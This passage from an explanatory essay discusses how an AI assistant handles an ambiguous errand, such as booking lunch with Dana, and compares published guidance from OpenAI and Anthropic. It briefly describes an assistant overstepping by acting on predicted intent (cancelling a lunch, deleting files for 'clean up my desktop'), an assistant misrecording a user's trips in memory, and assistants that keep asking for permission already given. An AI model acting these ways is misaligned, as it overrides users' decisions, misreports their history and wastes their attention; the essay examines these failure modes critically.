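2. Mark where each answer could come from. The calendar shows the free days. Earlier lunches suggest an hour, a length and a restaurant, and old mail suggests a tone. Only the user knows the purpose, and only Dana knows when Dana is free.
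3. Do what is safe and reversible. The assistant finds two free slots, so it no longer matters which existing events may move. It marks both as "Busy", checks that the restaurant charges nothing for cancelling, and drafts an invitation that also asks about food.
4. Put the remaining decisions into one message.
5. After the user replies, send the invitation, book the table once Dana has chosen a time, and report what was done and assumed.
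6. Record any correction together with the occasions it applies to.

The message might read: "I've drafted an invitation to Dana for Tuesday or Thursday at 12:30, for an hour, at the Thai place near your office. I'm assuming that this is a catch-up between friends and that the calendar entry can show Dana's name. Shall I send it?"

The user can read these 43 words in about fifteen seconds and answer with one tap. The message doesn't mention who pays, because the assistant has picked a restaurant in the user's usual price range and who pays would probably not change the booking. It states the purpose because a user who knows that Dana is a recruiter will notice at once if the assistant has got it wrong. The assistant can then change the restaurant and the calendar entry.

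Suppose the user replies, "Make it ninety minutes, Dana has news." The assistant should record both the length of this lunch and the reason for it. If it records only the length, it can't tell that this lunch was an exception. The five lunches would have lasted 60, 60, 60, 150 and 90 minutes, so an assistant that uses the average would book 84 minutes next time, although an ordinary lunch with Dana lasts an hour.

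Calendar Apprentice had the same problem in the 1990s. In an example that AI Engineer recounts, a user shortened a proposed meeting from 60 minutes to 30, and the program learned from the change. But the correction alone could not show whether the meeting was unusual or the user wanted shorter meetings from then on.

An assistant can make the opposite mistake and treat every correction as an exception, so the user has to repeat it each month. Asking "Just this time, or from now on?" after every correction would be tiresome. A sensible compromise is to ask when the user makes the same correction a second time.

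Summaries can also distort what happened. AI Engineer reports that one user discussed Thailand and Turkey as alternative destinations and visited only Thailand, but the assistant's memory recorded trips to both. A lunch assistant could similarly list a restaurant as a favourite when the user had considered and rejected it.

The procedure has weak points that better record-keeping would not fix. If the assistant doesn't recognise in the first step that the purpose of the lunch is an open detail, it will never mention the purpose, and the user may send an unsuitable invitation. The user may also tap "yes" without reading. If Dana doesn't reply, two slots stay blocked until the assistant releases them, so it needs a time limit.

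### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on how far their models should go beyond the words of a request. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gave the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). This is close to asking only when the answer could change what the assistant does.

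OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

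In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec warns against following instructions only literally, because that fails in cases users did not anticipate. It also warns against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because that replaces the user's judgment with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it. But the user decides whether to send it, however sure the model is of what they would conclude after more thought.

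An assistant can only predict what the user would endorse, which limits how far it should act on intent. Even a good prediction that the user would be glad to cancel lunch with a recruiter doesn't entitle the assistant to cancel it.

The Spec also has a new section on memory and context. According to KIberblick, models should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and should keep what the user said separate from what the model inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. It should also keep information in the setting where it belongs. If a user has told the model about a pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. By the same principle, an assistant would leave the word "recruiter" off a shared calendar.

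The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several suggestions, so giving only one would be too literal. Rewriting an essay's content would be too liberal if the user asked only for help with its flow, since they probably don't want the argument changed. On long tasks, the constitution asks Claude to avoid needless waiting, for example by making its choices clear and reversible, but to take special care before destructive actions.

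Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. On everyday requests, though, both documents tell the model to look past the wording and leave it to make the difficult judgment of how far. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case. It is harder to decide whether a user who always books quiet restaurants would want one for a birthday.

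These documents describe developers' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The Proactivity-Gym results show how large such a gap can be, although Oh and colleagues tested OpenAI models released before the October revision.

### Asking more or asking less

Some people think assistants should ask more, because the choices belong to the user. An assistant that silently picks a flight or a flavour makes a decision the user didn't delegate, and the user may never find out. The interviews in the *Morae* study support this view, and so does *iPrefBench*, where agents did better when they had to ask about unspecified details before starting.

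Others argue that users delegate an errand to avoid making those decisions. Someone who has to answer six questions about lunch has more or less arranged it themselves. Users also exercise authority by handing over small choices, so an agent that keeps asking for permission it already has disregards their decision. Frequent prompts may even weaken the user's control if people stop reading them.

Both sides can agree that an assistant should confirm an expensive, irreversible purchase and needn't ask which of two identical chargers to buy. They disagree about the many choices in between, where several facts would help to settle the matter:

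| Fact to measure | Favours asking more | Favours asking less |
|---|---|---|
| How often the user's answer changes the plan | Often | Hardly ever |
| Whether users notice a wrong guess in time to undo it | They usually don't | They usually do |
| Whether users still refuse bad proposals after a month of prompts | They do | They approve nearly everything |
| Whether one answer settles later cases | It does | Each case is different |

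A developer could get the first figure from ordinary use by recording the assistant's best guess before each question and comparing it with the user's answer. In the earlier dentist example, asking was better than acting if the guess was wrong more than about 13% of the time. Questions like that one are worth the interruption if the guess is wrong a third of the time, but the assistant is asking too often if its guess is wrong only 2% of the time.

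The second figure is harder to get, because users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. A developer could show a sample of users the alternatives the assistant passed over and ask whether they would have chosen differently. This would also separate the choices users care about from those that only a reviewer would count as ambiguous, such as the flavour of the sparkling water.

The answers will differ between users and between tasks. A default that suits Proactivity-Gym's Reviewer will annoy its Operator, and the same person may be an Operator for groceries and a Reviewer for anything sent to a client.
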